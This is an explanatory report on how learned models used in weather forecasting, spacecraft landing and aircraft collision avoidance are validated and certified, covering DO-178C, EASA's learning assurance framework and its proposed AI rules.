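# Validating and Certifying Machine Learning Outputs in Safety-Critical Physical Decisions

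## Which dangerous physical decisions use learned models, and what does it mean to validate one?

Machine learning makes software by fitting a mathematical model to data instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Forecasters already use such models when a hurricane approaches, and engineers are trying them in landers and aircraft. A *learned output* is anything the fitted model produces, such as a forecast, a hazard map, a detected object or a recommended manoeuvre. People or machines then act on it, and if it is wrong, the action can destroy a vehicle or kill someone. Validating a learned output means showing that it is right for that use, which takes more than a good test score.

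### Four decisions

Decisions to evacuate a coast, hold a flight or scrub a launch rest on forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes the case of Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore in the Florida Panhandle in 2026. Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

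A lander descending to the Moon or Mars must commit to a landing site while it is still too high to resolve the smaller hazards. *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. A neural network trained on images of terrain can mark the hazards as they come into view.

Large aircraft carry transponders, radios that transmit the aircraft's identity and altitude when queried. Gliders and ultralights may carry none, so other aircraft have to find them by radar or camera. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) presents a camera-based system for this task, which engineers call "detect and avoid".

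Once a system has detected another aircraft, it has to choose which way to go. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main systems, neither of which is a learned model in the ordinary sense. TCAS, which US regulations require on larger turbine aircraft, follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up a score for each manoeuvre in a large table that an optimisation program filled in beforehand. Researchers have trained neural networks to compress that table.

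### How developers train and test a model

The usual method is supervised learning, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, describes in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as photographs of terrain with the boulders marked. The model produces an answer for each example, a cost function measures how far that answer lies from the known one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring the cost down. Developers keep some examples apart as a *test set*, and the model's performance there is the score that they report. (They also use a "validation set", to tune settings such as the number of layers in a network. The name is jargon from machine learning and has little to do with validation in the engineer's sense.)

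The known answers for a weather model come from past weather. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) trained its AI models on decades of "analysis" data, reconstructions of the state of the atmosphere. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the reconstructions came mainly from the agency's older physics-based models.

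A test score is normally an average, so rare errors barely affect it. Suppose a hazard detector classifies 10,000 patches of ground, ten of which hold a boulder big enough to topple the lander. A detector that labels every patch safe is 99.9% accurate but useless, because it misses every boulder. These misses are *false safes*, dangerous conditions labeled safe. The opposite error, a *false alarm*, is a safe condition labeled dangerous. Accuracy counts both errors equally, although a false alarm typically wastes some fuel or causes a delay, while a false safe can destroy the vehicle.

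A detector that labels every patch dangerous produces no false safes, but the vehicle it guides never lands. Designers therefore have to assign a penalty to each kind of error. In ACAS X, the optimisation gives a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The smaller penalties matter for safety too. Needless alerts distract pilots and erode their trust, as Katz and colleagues point out, and a pilot who has stopped trusting the alerts may not act on a necessary one.

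NOAA's hybrid ensemble is a real example of the averaging problem. An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is, and this one pools 31 AI-based members with 31 physics-based ones. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that it beats both of its components on most major measures, but that NOAA is still working to improve its forecasts of hurricane intensity. For anyone deciding whether to evacuate, hurricane intensity is almost the only measure that matters. Patel and colleagues address the same concern in choosing a landing site by penalizing each site's score for detail the lander cannot yet resolve. In their simulations, this improved the worst 1% of landings compared with choosing by the mean score, most of all where the fine detail appeared late.

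### When conditions change

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot show how a model will perform when the source changes. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. EASA warns that this shift is likely when data come from another time or environment. The agency's definition of *generalisation* covers only unseen data from the same distribution as the training set, so a model can generalise well and still fail on a kind of storm that was absent from its training data.

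Engineers respond by declaring an *operational domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which they have gathered evidence. For a landing camera, that might be a band of altitudes, a range of sun angles and certain kinds of terrain. (EASA uses a separate term, "operational design domain", for the part of the system that contains the model.) A declared domain can still include conditions so rare that the training data barely cover them, which EASA calls edge cases. The description can also leave out a variable that matters. If the landing camera's domain lists altitude and sun angle but not dust, a dusty picture counts as inside it. EASA calls such data "novelty". The operational domain is central to EASA's approach, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, observes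 that developers have had no further guidance on how to define one.

### From data to action

A learned model is one step in a longer process. The model produces an output from data, a person or another program checks that output, someone makes a decision, and then a vehicle or a crowd of people moves. Errors can enter at any step.

Errors can come from the data or the model. EASA gives the example of a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit among Celsius readings, which goes unnoticed because the value falls within the expected range. As for models, Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told The Straits Times that individual ones can "wildly flip" their predicted tracks from one run to the next.

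The human check can fail too. In May 2024 an AI model called Nadocast gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of Pittsburgh two days ahead, which is small but hundreds of times the normal chance. Forecasters at the local National Weather Service office examined the underlying weather data, found nothing worrying and dismissed the signal. Three tornadoes followed on 11 May. Six more came on 17 May, after the model had again shown a small chance. Matthew Kramar, the office's science officer, thinks the service should probably have issued some kind of alert, according to Morrison's *AI is improving Pittsburgh's tornado forecasting, but its full potential isn't clear*. The forecasters had discarded useful information, much as conventional software on the Japanese lunar lander Hakuto-R rejected a correct altitude reading before its crash in 2023. Two episodes do not prove Nadocast reliable.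 Tornadoes should follow only about 3% of its 3% forecasts, and it takes a long record to tell whether they do. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters urged the same restraint after AI models did well on Hurricane Melissa in 2025, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).

A sound forecast can still lead to a decision that looks wrong afterwards. Morrison describes a stadium concert in Pittsburgh that the singer Morgan Wallen cancelled because of the threat of severe weather. Six tornadoes touched down that day, but south of the city and hours before the show was due to start. In hindsight, the cancellation was a false alarm for the stadium, although the threat to the region was real. A better regional forecast score would not be enough to decide whether to cancel a concert, because that also depends on how long it takes to empty the stands and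 what a cancellation costs.

The last link is the action, which may not match what the software assumes. TCAS calculates its advice assuming that the pilot will respond after five seconds and then climb or descend with a steady acceleration. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another. Katz and colleagues say the mismatch between the software's assumptions and what people did contributed to the accident. Pilot procedures give the advisory priority over the controller's instruction.

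Validating the model therefore doesn't validate the decision, because the model is only one of the links the decision depends on. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask what decision or action a system may influence, and whether the role it leaves to people is realistic. The agency also grades systems by how much authority they take over from people. It adds that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That seems reasonable, but safety then depends on the check, which was the Pittsburgh forecasters' role.

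### Verification, validation and certification

*Verification* shows that a system meets its written requirements. *Validation* shows that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the intended use. NASA's systems engineering handbook expresses verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" *Certification* is an authority's formal finding, based on the evidence submitted, that a product meets the applicable rules.

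TCAS, which is conventional software, shows how verification, validation and certification differ. In simplified form, the logic in its published standard is to project a climb and a descent, pick whichever gives more vertical separation from the other aircraft, and issue the gentlest advisory that achieves a required minimum, which is 400 feet in Katz and colleagues' worked example. A manufacturer verifies its unit by showing that it follows this logic. Aviation authorities certify the equipment and its installation. But the design assumed the traffic densities of the 1990s, and as traffic grew, TCAS began to issue large numbers of nuisance alerts, especially around busy airports. A unit can issue such an alert while following the standard exactly, so verification cannot find the fault, which is in the requirements. Finding it requires validation, through trials with airline pilots in everyday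 traffic and then monitoring once the system is in service.

In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS performed as intended and conclude that helicopters need their own version of ACAS X.

Developers need more than high accuracy to certify a learned model. They have to find the model's limits, including how it behaves in conditions unlike its training data, and show that those limits create no unacceptable risk, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. How much evidence they need depends on the harm a failure could do, which aviation grades by design assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E.

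### Limits of nature and limits of the vehicle

One way to validate a learned model is to check its output against a *physical constraint*, a limit that nature sets regardless of the vehicle, such as the shape of the ground or the balances that the atmosphere must obey. A conventional weather model solves the equations that express those balances. The AI hurricane models do not rely on those equations, the meteorologist Michael Lowry told KJZZ, so their forecasts should be tested against the balances.

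A *vehicle constraint* is a limit specific to one vehicle, such as the slope it can stand on, the gusts it can withstand, or the fuel it has left. Airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, so TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend, sometimes at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A small drone may not be able to climb or descend that fast, so the versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft use lower vertical rates and compensate with turns. A landing site must satisfy both kinds of constraint. A hazard map can correctly show a flat, clear site that the lander cannot reach, which is why *Safe and Fuel-Efficient Motion Planning for Lunar Propulsive Drones* (2026) pairs camera-based hazard detection with a calculation of which sites are within reach.

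Engineers may be able to reuse evidence about the terrain for the next lander, but not evidence about what one particular lander can tolerate. Under a general NASA rule, they must verify and validate a reused product for its new system, whatever its "pedigree" in the old one.

### Who approves

Regulators approve aircraft equipment. For a collision-avoidance system, standards bodies first bring regulators, manufacturers, operators and unions together to agree on what the system must do. The US Federal Aviation Administration or EASA then issues an order telling manufacturers how to comply, and separately approves the installation on each type of aircraft.

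The weather service approves its own forecasts. The NOAA team that built the agency's AI models decided in the summer of 2025 that they were ready, according to WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), and NOAA introduced them that December. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) put an upgrade into effect on 27 July 2026. A month earlier, the service's own evaluation unit had added the models to its scoring system, according to *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026). The notice calls this "verification". Meteorologists use that word for comparing a forecast with the weather that followed, which is closer to what engineers call validation.

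An uncrewed lander is assessed through its own mission's reviews. At NASA, the project team writes a verification plan, holds reviews before the tests, and passes the evidence to a certifying authority for the flight. The agency assigns each payload a risk class from A to D, which is the starting point for deciding how formal the verification must be. The project manager and the systems engineer decide which risks are acceptable, given the cost and schedule.

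## Why do the existing rules for certifying software not fit a trained model?

Aviation authorities approve airborne software largely on evidence about how people wrote it. Developers state what the software must do, break that down into requirements detailed enough to code from, and keep records linking the code to those requirements. A neural network also runs on code, but its behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training algorithm set, and nobody chose those numbers to meet a requirement.

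### From a hazard to a line of code

Three industry documents guide most of this work, and *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how they fit together. Engineers use ARP4761 (now in revision A) to consider what would happen if each aircraft function failed and to grade the severity. They use ARP4754A (replaced by revision B in 2023) to turn the results into requirements for each system and decide where it needs backups and monitors. DO-178C then covers the software inside the system.

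"Failure" here includes doing the wrong thing as well as doing nothing. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that doing the wrong thing is often more serious. A pilot will turn to the backup if the altimeter goes blank, but may trust an altimeter that reads 500 feet too high.

The severity of a failure determines how rare it must be and which design assurance level (DAL) the software needs. The table gives both for large aircraft. The severities and targets come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the levels from DO-178C.

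| Severity | Typical effect | Target, per flight hour | Software DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
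| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

These targets apply to system failures. Engineers can often estimate failure rates for physical parts, because pumps and circuits wear out at measurable rates. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in its design is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. The FAA calls such a mistake an "error" and distinguishes it from a failure, although an error can cause one. It also accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it lets manufacturers instead use *development assurance*, a planned effort to find and correct errors, which must be more rigorous where the consequences are worse.

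Airbus once objected to treating a development assurance level (DAL) as a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, for example level A. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. "Level C" describes how thoroughly people developed the software and does not mean one failure in 100,000 hours.

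To see how the process works, suppose a warning system uses a map and the aircraft's position to stop pilots from taxiing onto a runway without permission.

1. **Hazard.** The aircraft crosses the hold line, where it should wait, and enters a runway in use. Engineers judge a missing warning to be a major failure, so the software needs level C.
2. **System requirement.** Warn the crew before the aircraft crosses a hold line without clearance.
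3. **High-level software requirement.** Warn when the distance to the line is less than the stopping distance plus 10 metres, unless the crew has entered a clearance.
4. **Low-level requirement.** Calculate the stopping distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a, the braking deceleration, is 2 m/s².
5. **Code.** `if (d < v*v/(2*a) + 10 && !cleared) warn();`
6. **Tests.** At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 25 metres. The software must therefore warn at 34 metres, stay silent at 36, and stay silent at 34 if the crew has entered a clearance.

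A reviewer can start at any of these steps and follow the links up to the hazard or down to the tests. The developers also measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose a programmer left in a line that silences the warning above 30 m/s. No requirement mentions the line, so the tests probably won't run it, and the coverage report will show that it was missed. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and levels B and A add stricter checks on the decisions within the code.

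### What breaks when a network replaces the code

If a camera and a neural network replace the map, the system has to recognise the sign beside the hold line. The hazard and the system requirement stay the same. A developer can still write "detect holding-position signs" as a high-level requirement, but cannot write the low-level requirement specifying which arrangements of pixels are signs. The same problem arises when a detect-and-avoid camera has to recognise aircraft. An aircraft seen head-on may look like a dot with a thin line through it, and a description that covers every such dot will also cover birds.

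Developers supply labelled pictures instead. Luettig and colleagues conclude that the data then take the place of the low-level requirements, so a gap in the data is a gap in the specification. The labelling instructions also become part of the specification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector for which outside companies label the images according to precise instructions, and a random sample from each batch is checked for quality. That check should catch careless labelling but not a mistake in the instructions, because the training and test images would share the mistake and the network would pass its tests.

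The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, cause a different problem. A reviewer who wonders why the warning code contains the number 10 can find the reason in the high-level requirement, but an individual weight has its value only because the training algorithm left it there. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, regard it as practically impossible to map weights to particular functions, and conclude that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows. But developers would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is feasible for a short table of settings but not for a large network.

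Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way, because a network passes the check easily. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so almost any image runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input reached 100% code coverage. Replacing the weights with random numbers would not lower the score. Researchers have tried counting the neurons a test activates instead of the lines of code it runs, but studies cited by Luettig and colleagues found that this doesn't cover behaviour in the same way.

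The distinction between errors and failures also doesn't hold for a trained model. Suppose a network is required to recognise 98% of signs, and testing shows that it does. It still misses one sign in fifty, even though nothing has worn out and nobody has necessarily made a mistake in the requirements, design or code. Luettig and colleagues add that distribution shift can raise the miss rate in service, even if the developers did everything right. That is partly a matter of chance, like a hardware failure, but ageing is not the only cause.

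They see two ways to handle this. Engineers can rely on requirements and development assurance alone, leaving the safety assessment as it is, or they can also add a failure probability for the network to the assessment, as they would for a pump. The runway-detector paper sets such a probability, one failure in 10,000 approaches, alongside level C. It counts approaches because the detector runs only during them. Luettig and colleagues say that how to calculate a network's reliability is still an open research question.

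Aviation already accepts systems that meet their accuracy requirements only most of the time, which weakens the objection that networks are unacceptable simply because they are sometimes wrong. Luettig and colleagues cite satellite navigation for visual flight, which must be accurate to 0.124 nautical miles only 95% of the time. But engineers understand the causes of those errors comparatively well and can correct some of them mathematically. Nobody has an equivalent account of which images a network will get wrong.

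### The committee's gap analysis

Many of these problems had been documented by 2021. In 2019, SAE International, which publishes the ARP documents, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI. Its report AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), compares the existing system, software and hardware standards with a typical machine-learning development process. It also sets out what a new standard would need, and the committee later drafted one, ED-324/ARP6983.

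*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarises the committee's conclusion that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. The committee was concerned about traceability and explainability, whether training data are complete and representative, and unintended behaviours that conventional checks are unlikely to find. It also worried about connecting a component with probabilistic outputs to systems designed for deterministic inputs.

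Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft, and that this conversion can subtly change its answers. The network used in flight may therefore differ from the one that was tested.

Luettig and colleagues, writing three years after the committee, found problems with maintenance and tools. A change to certified software triggers recertification, but developers may need to retrain a network regularly as conditions change. DO-178C's companion standard on tools requires developers to qualify a tool (show that they can trust it) if it could introduce an error and nobody checks its output. Machine learning involves many more tools than ordinary programming, and checking their output by hand is futile when there are thousands of datasets.

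### The case that the existing rules are enough

The opposing argument is based on the fact that the strict objectives do not apply at every level. At level D, DO-178C requires evidence about high-level requirements but not low-level ones. In their paper on low-criticality applications, Dmitriev and colleagues therefore proposed writing the high-level requirements in ordinary language and treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. Developers then do not have to trace the weights or show that the tests cover them, and they can meet all the applicable objectives. The argument assumes that the network is trained before it enters service and does not change afterwards. It seems sound as a reading of the rules, but it gives no new reason to trust a network, because it relies on level D requiring little evidence about the inside of any software.

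Collins Aerospace built a small level D network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it complies with existing rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins. The pilot can ignore the advice. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so the developers presumably had a correct answer to compare it with, whereas there is no such algorithm for a network that reads signs.

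The most detailed claim for level C comes from *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking when an aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. The system runs two networks side by side, one with 19 layers in its main part and the other with 50. Different people built them in different programming languages. The team trained one on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from another simulator, X-Plane. A monitor compares the outputs and blocks them if the networks disagree about the type of sign or its position in the image. The team argues that, with this arrangement, each network needs only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

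The team then assessed its own work against 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. It reports meeting 14 directly. It met four more by testing the networks, but not the finished code on aircraft hardware. It justified the remaining five by the two-network architecture, although its detailed table uses that justification for only four and lists the fifth as outside the study. Those four concern traceability and test coverage, objectives that a network cannot meet in the ordinary way. The gap analysis therefore still holds, and the team used redundancy as a substitute for the missing evidence.

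That substitute is good enough only if both networks are rarely wrong together. The team took care to keep them different, but both learned from simulated images of the same three airports, San Francisco, Boston and San Diego. A faded or damaged sign of a kind that neither simulator draws would be new to both networks. If both miss a sign, the monitor presumably has no disagreement to detect.

The monitor is also fairly tolerant. To check whether the two predicted boxes agree on position, it divides the area where they overlap by the total area they cover, and it accepts anything above 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can pass while sharing slightly less than half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not base it on a measured rate of shared mistakes.

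The data requirements also cover a narrow range of conditions. The signs are 10 to 16 metres away, seen from a camera 1.0 to 1.9 metres above the ground, which is lower than an airliner's cockpit. The aircraft in the earlier example needed 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A system that first read the sign at 16 metres would warn that crew too late, even if it met all 23 objectives.

The runway-detector paper narrows its task in another way, by training the network on every runway it will encounter in operation. The paper calls this "healthy overfitting". Overfitting usually means that a model matches its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. Training on every runway is a sensible precaution if the list of runways is fixed, but it provides no evidence about how the network would perform on any other runway.

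Regulators may not accept that two level D networks can make a level C system. Luettig and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that two networks stay independent, or that a monitor can reliably detect when one of them is performing badly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The team bases its case on redundancy, which is a stronger reason, but it would still have to persuade the agency.

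Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) accept that conventional processes can work up to level C for selected applications, but consider them insufficient above it. They cite the runway-sign work as an example, so this is not independent confirmation. Dmitriev and colleagues left the most demanding version of their system, for fully autonomous taxiing at level A or B, to future work. In the level C version, when the two networks disagree, the monitor withholds the output and the pilot can look out of the window. An aircraft taxiing itself would need another source of information or a safe way to stop.

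## What do aviation regulators now ask for?

EASA has gone further than the FAA in describing the evidence that could replace the detailed requirements and code reviews developers cannot provide for a trained network. It wants developers to define the conditions a model is meant for, show that the data cover those conditions, test the model before and after installing it on the aircraft's computer, and keep measuring its performance in service. Most of this is still a proposal, and Europe has no general aviation rule in force that deals specifically with machine learning. The FAA decides what evidence to accept project by project.

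### How much authority the system takes

EASA uses two scales. The design assurance level depends on the harm a failure could cause, while the AI level depends on how much authority people give the system. The AI levels run from 0 to 3, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the sub-levels. The table applies them to an imaginary system that detects other aircraft.

| AI level | Who decides | What the traffic detector might do |
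|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody acts on the output directly | Store pictures of passing aircraft for later study |
| 1A | A person, with a fuller picture of the situation | Mark another aircraft on the pilot's display |
| 1B | A person, with help in choosing | Suggest a right turn |
| 2A | The system, in support of a person's goal and under that person's oversight | Turn right unless the pilot overrides it |
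| 2B | The system and a person, working towards a shared goal | Share the task of avoiding traffic with the pilot, and change the division of work as the situation develops |
| 3A | The system, though a person can step in | Steer a drone around traffic and alert a remote operator if it cannot |
| 3B | The system alone | Steer a drone that nobody supervises |

At Level 2A, unlike Level 1B, a wrong output can move the aircraft without anyone accepting it. But a system can have more influence than its level indicates. If a suggestion to turn right appears two seconds before a collision, the pilot has no time to judge it and will probably obey. EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

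A low AI level does not imply a low assurance level. A display at 1A may still need level C software, because a pilot who trusts it may spend less time looking out of the window.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and the first approval at Level 3B in 2050. The practical question for now is therefore how to approve Level 1.

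### The W-shaped process, worked through for a traffic detector

Engineers draw the traditional development process as a V. Developers work down the left side from the aircraft's needs to detailed requirements and code, then up the right side, testing each piece against the requirement at the same height. EASA adds another V in front for data and training, making a W. At the middle peak, the trained model has passed its tests on the developers' own computers. By the end of the W, the developers have shown that it also works on the aircraft's computer, as part of the complete system. EASA calls the planned evidence about data and training *learning assurance*.

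Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that marks other aircraft on the pilot's display, at AI level 1A and design assurance level C. The numbers below are invented.

The company starts with the operational domain. It decides that the system will work by day, in visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and must find other aircraft up to 3 kilometres away. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, that gives the pilot 30 seconds. The company then has to describe those conditions in terms of pixels, the network's only input. If each pixel covers 0.75 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres, a glider with 15-metre wings flying straight at the camera is 20 pixels wide and about one pixel tall. The description of what the network must handle therefore includes objects of that size and shape against sky, cloud, forest and snow.

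The company then sets its data requirements, which specify how many pictures it needs of each kind of aircraft at each distance and against each background, where the pictures may come from, and how people should label them. According to Halldale, EASA also wants developers to keep the datasets independent of each other. This is easy to get wrong with video, because two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the network is tested on a picture it has effectively already seen in training. The company should therefore keep all the pictures from any one flight in the same set.

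The company also has to show that the data leave no dangerous gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggested approach of dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking how much data falls into each one and how stable the model is there. If the company divides distance, sun angle and visibility into ten bands each, it gets 1,000 boxes, which it could plausibly fill. With ten such variables it gets ten billion boxes, and most will be empty however long it flies. Developers therefore have to argue that some variables don't matter or some combinations cannot occur, and those arguments become part of the evidence.

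Before training the network, the company chooses its type, the cost function and the rule for stopping. It records the settings and software versions so that someone else could repeat the training.

Model verification follows, at the middle peak of the W. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA expects limits on how far performance may fall on new data, tests against the requirements, and evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout its domain. The domain includes "corner cases", which combine several rare conditions, such as a white glider over snow with the sun low behind it. To test stability, the company might darken each picture slightly or shift it by one pixel. If the glider's marker then disappears, the network was relying on features that are too easily disrupted.

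Next, the company converts the network to run on the small computer in the aircraft, often by storing the weights less precisely. This can change the results. If the system marks objects that score above 0.50, a distant glider that scored 0.51 on the developers' computer may score 0.49 after the conversion and no longer be marked. Average accuracy might hardly change because few objects score so close to the threshold, but faint and distant aircraft are the most likely to. The company therefore has to repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer and examine where the results differ. Finally, it connects the camera and the display, tests the whole system against its original requirements, and has people outside the development team check the data and training work.

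All of this substitutes for tracing behaviour to written requirements. EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the agency's latest concept paper. The developer of the hypothetical detector cannot explain why the network marked a particular glider, but can show that the picture fell within the conditions tested. The substitute is only as good as the description of the domain, and the W may not reveal a condition the company left out, such as dirt on the lens.

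EASA developed the method with help from Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera systems for aircraft. Daedalean says in *Robust & Safe* that it proposed a concept for learning assurance in May 2020 and that EASA used the concept in its first guidance. The two also wrote two reports together, totalling more than 200 pages. A regulator facing a new technology needs help from people who build it, but Daedalean wants approval for its own product under the method it helped to design.

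### What the proposed rules would require

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. These systems correspond to Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's classification of AI.

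The data provisions largely follow the first half of the W. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define the operational domain, show that their training, validation and test data represent it, and keep records of where the data came from. They would also have to design the system so that operators understand its limitations and can intervene safely. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a pilot training company, adds that before seeking authorisation, an organisation would need a full risk assessment that covers hazards specific to AI as well as ordinary failures.

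EASA also proposes initially limiting how critical a function an AI system may perform and banning safety-related systems from learning in operation. If a traffic detector kept adjusting its weights in flight, it would soon differ from the version EASA had examined, and two aircraft of the same type would carry different detectors. Developers could still retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

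The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI. These apply to aircraft equipment only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take them into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* highlights the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The NPA's provisions on risk assessment, data, explainability and the role of people cover much the same topics. A manufacturer should therefore be able to deal with one authority and one set of evidence.

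Before the general standards can affect an aircraft, a second NPA must connect them to individual areas of aviation regulation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, covering matters from airworthiness and drones to pilot licensing and aerodromes. EASA planned to publish the second NPA in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In September 2026, Ryan still described it as a future step.

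Today, a manufacturer has to meet the ordinary certification rules plus any conditions EASA sets for its particular project. EASA describes the 2024 concept paper, which contains the current version of the W, as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to the paper in a *certification review item*, which records how the agency and an applicant will handle an unusual issue. In its AI roadmap, EASA says it is already applying the concept papers to projects through *special conditions*, extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules did not anticipate. Applicants must meet these conditions, so the papers can affect what a particular company has to do even though they are not generally binding.

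### What pilots object to

The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan reports that six months later, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. The most detailed public objections come from the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, which explained its position to Halldale.

The association wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. That conflicts with Level 2, where the system can act before anyone approves the action. EASA's safeguard is that a person oversees the system and can override it. Whether that is enough depends on how much time the person has. A pilot can easily override a system that changes the radio frequency, but may not have time to stop one that turns the aircraft sharply near the ground.

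It also calls for regulators to hold AI to the same standards as every other system, and describes "black boxes" as unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA agrees if "the same standards" means the same level of safety, since it says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. Requiring the same evidence, however, would exclude most neural networks above level D, because nobody can trace their weights to requirements. EASA is prepared to accept different evidence. The pilots have reason to ask whether that evidence is equally strong, and nobody can yet judge this from an approved safety-critical product.

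The association also worries that a system may reach the limit of its domain and either stop answering or give an invented answer without alerting the pilot. EASA told Halldale that the proposal addresses behaviour outside the domain. In a separate dispute, the association wants companies to use data from pilots' flights only with pilots' collective consent and with payment for any commercial benefit. A developer that cannot get this data may have to train its model on a narrower set of conditions, which could affect safety.

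### The June 2026 concept paper

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

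The AI Act requires human oversight, which is the obvious difficulty at Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA suggests "remote oversight", in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring. Remote oversight fails if the system does not detect its own problems. Delegated oversight does not rely on the system to report them, but someone has to show that the independent system works.

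The same blog post describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, the required assurance level could drop by one step if the developer shows that the system makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

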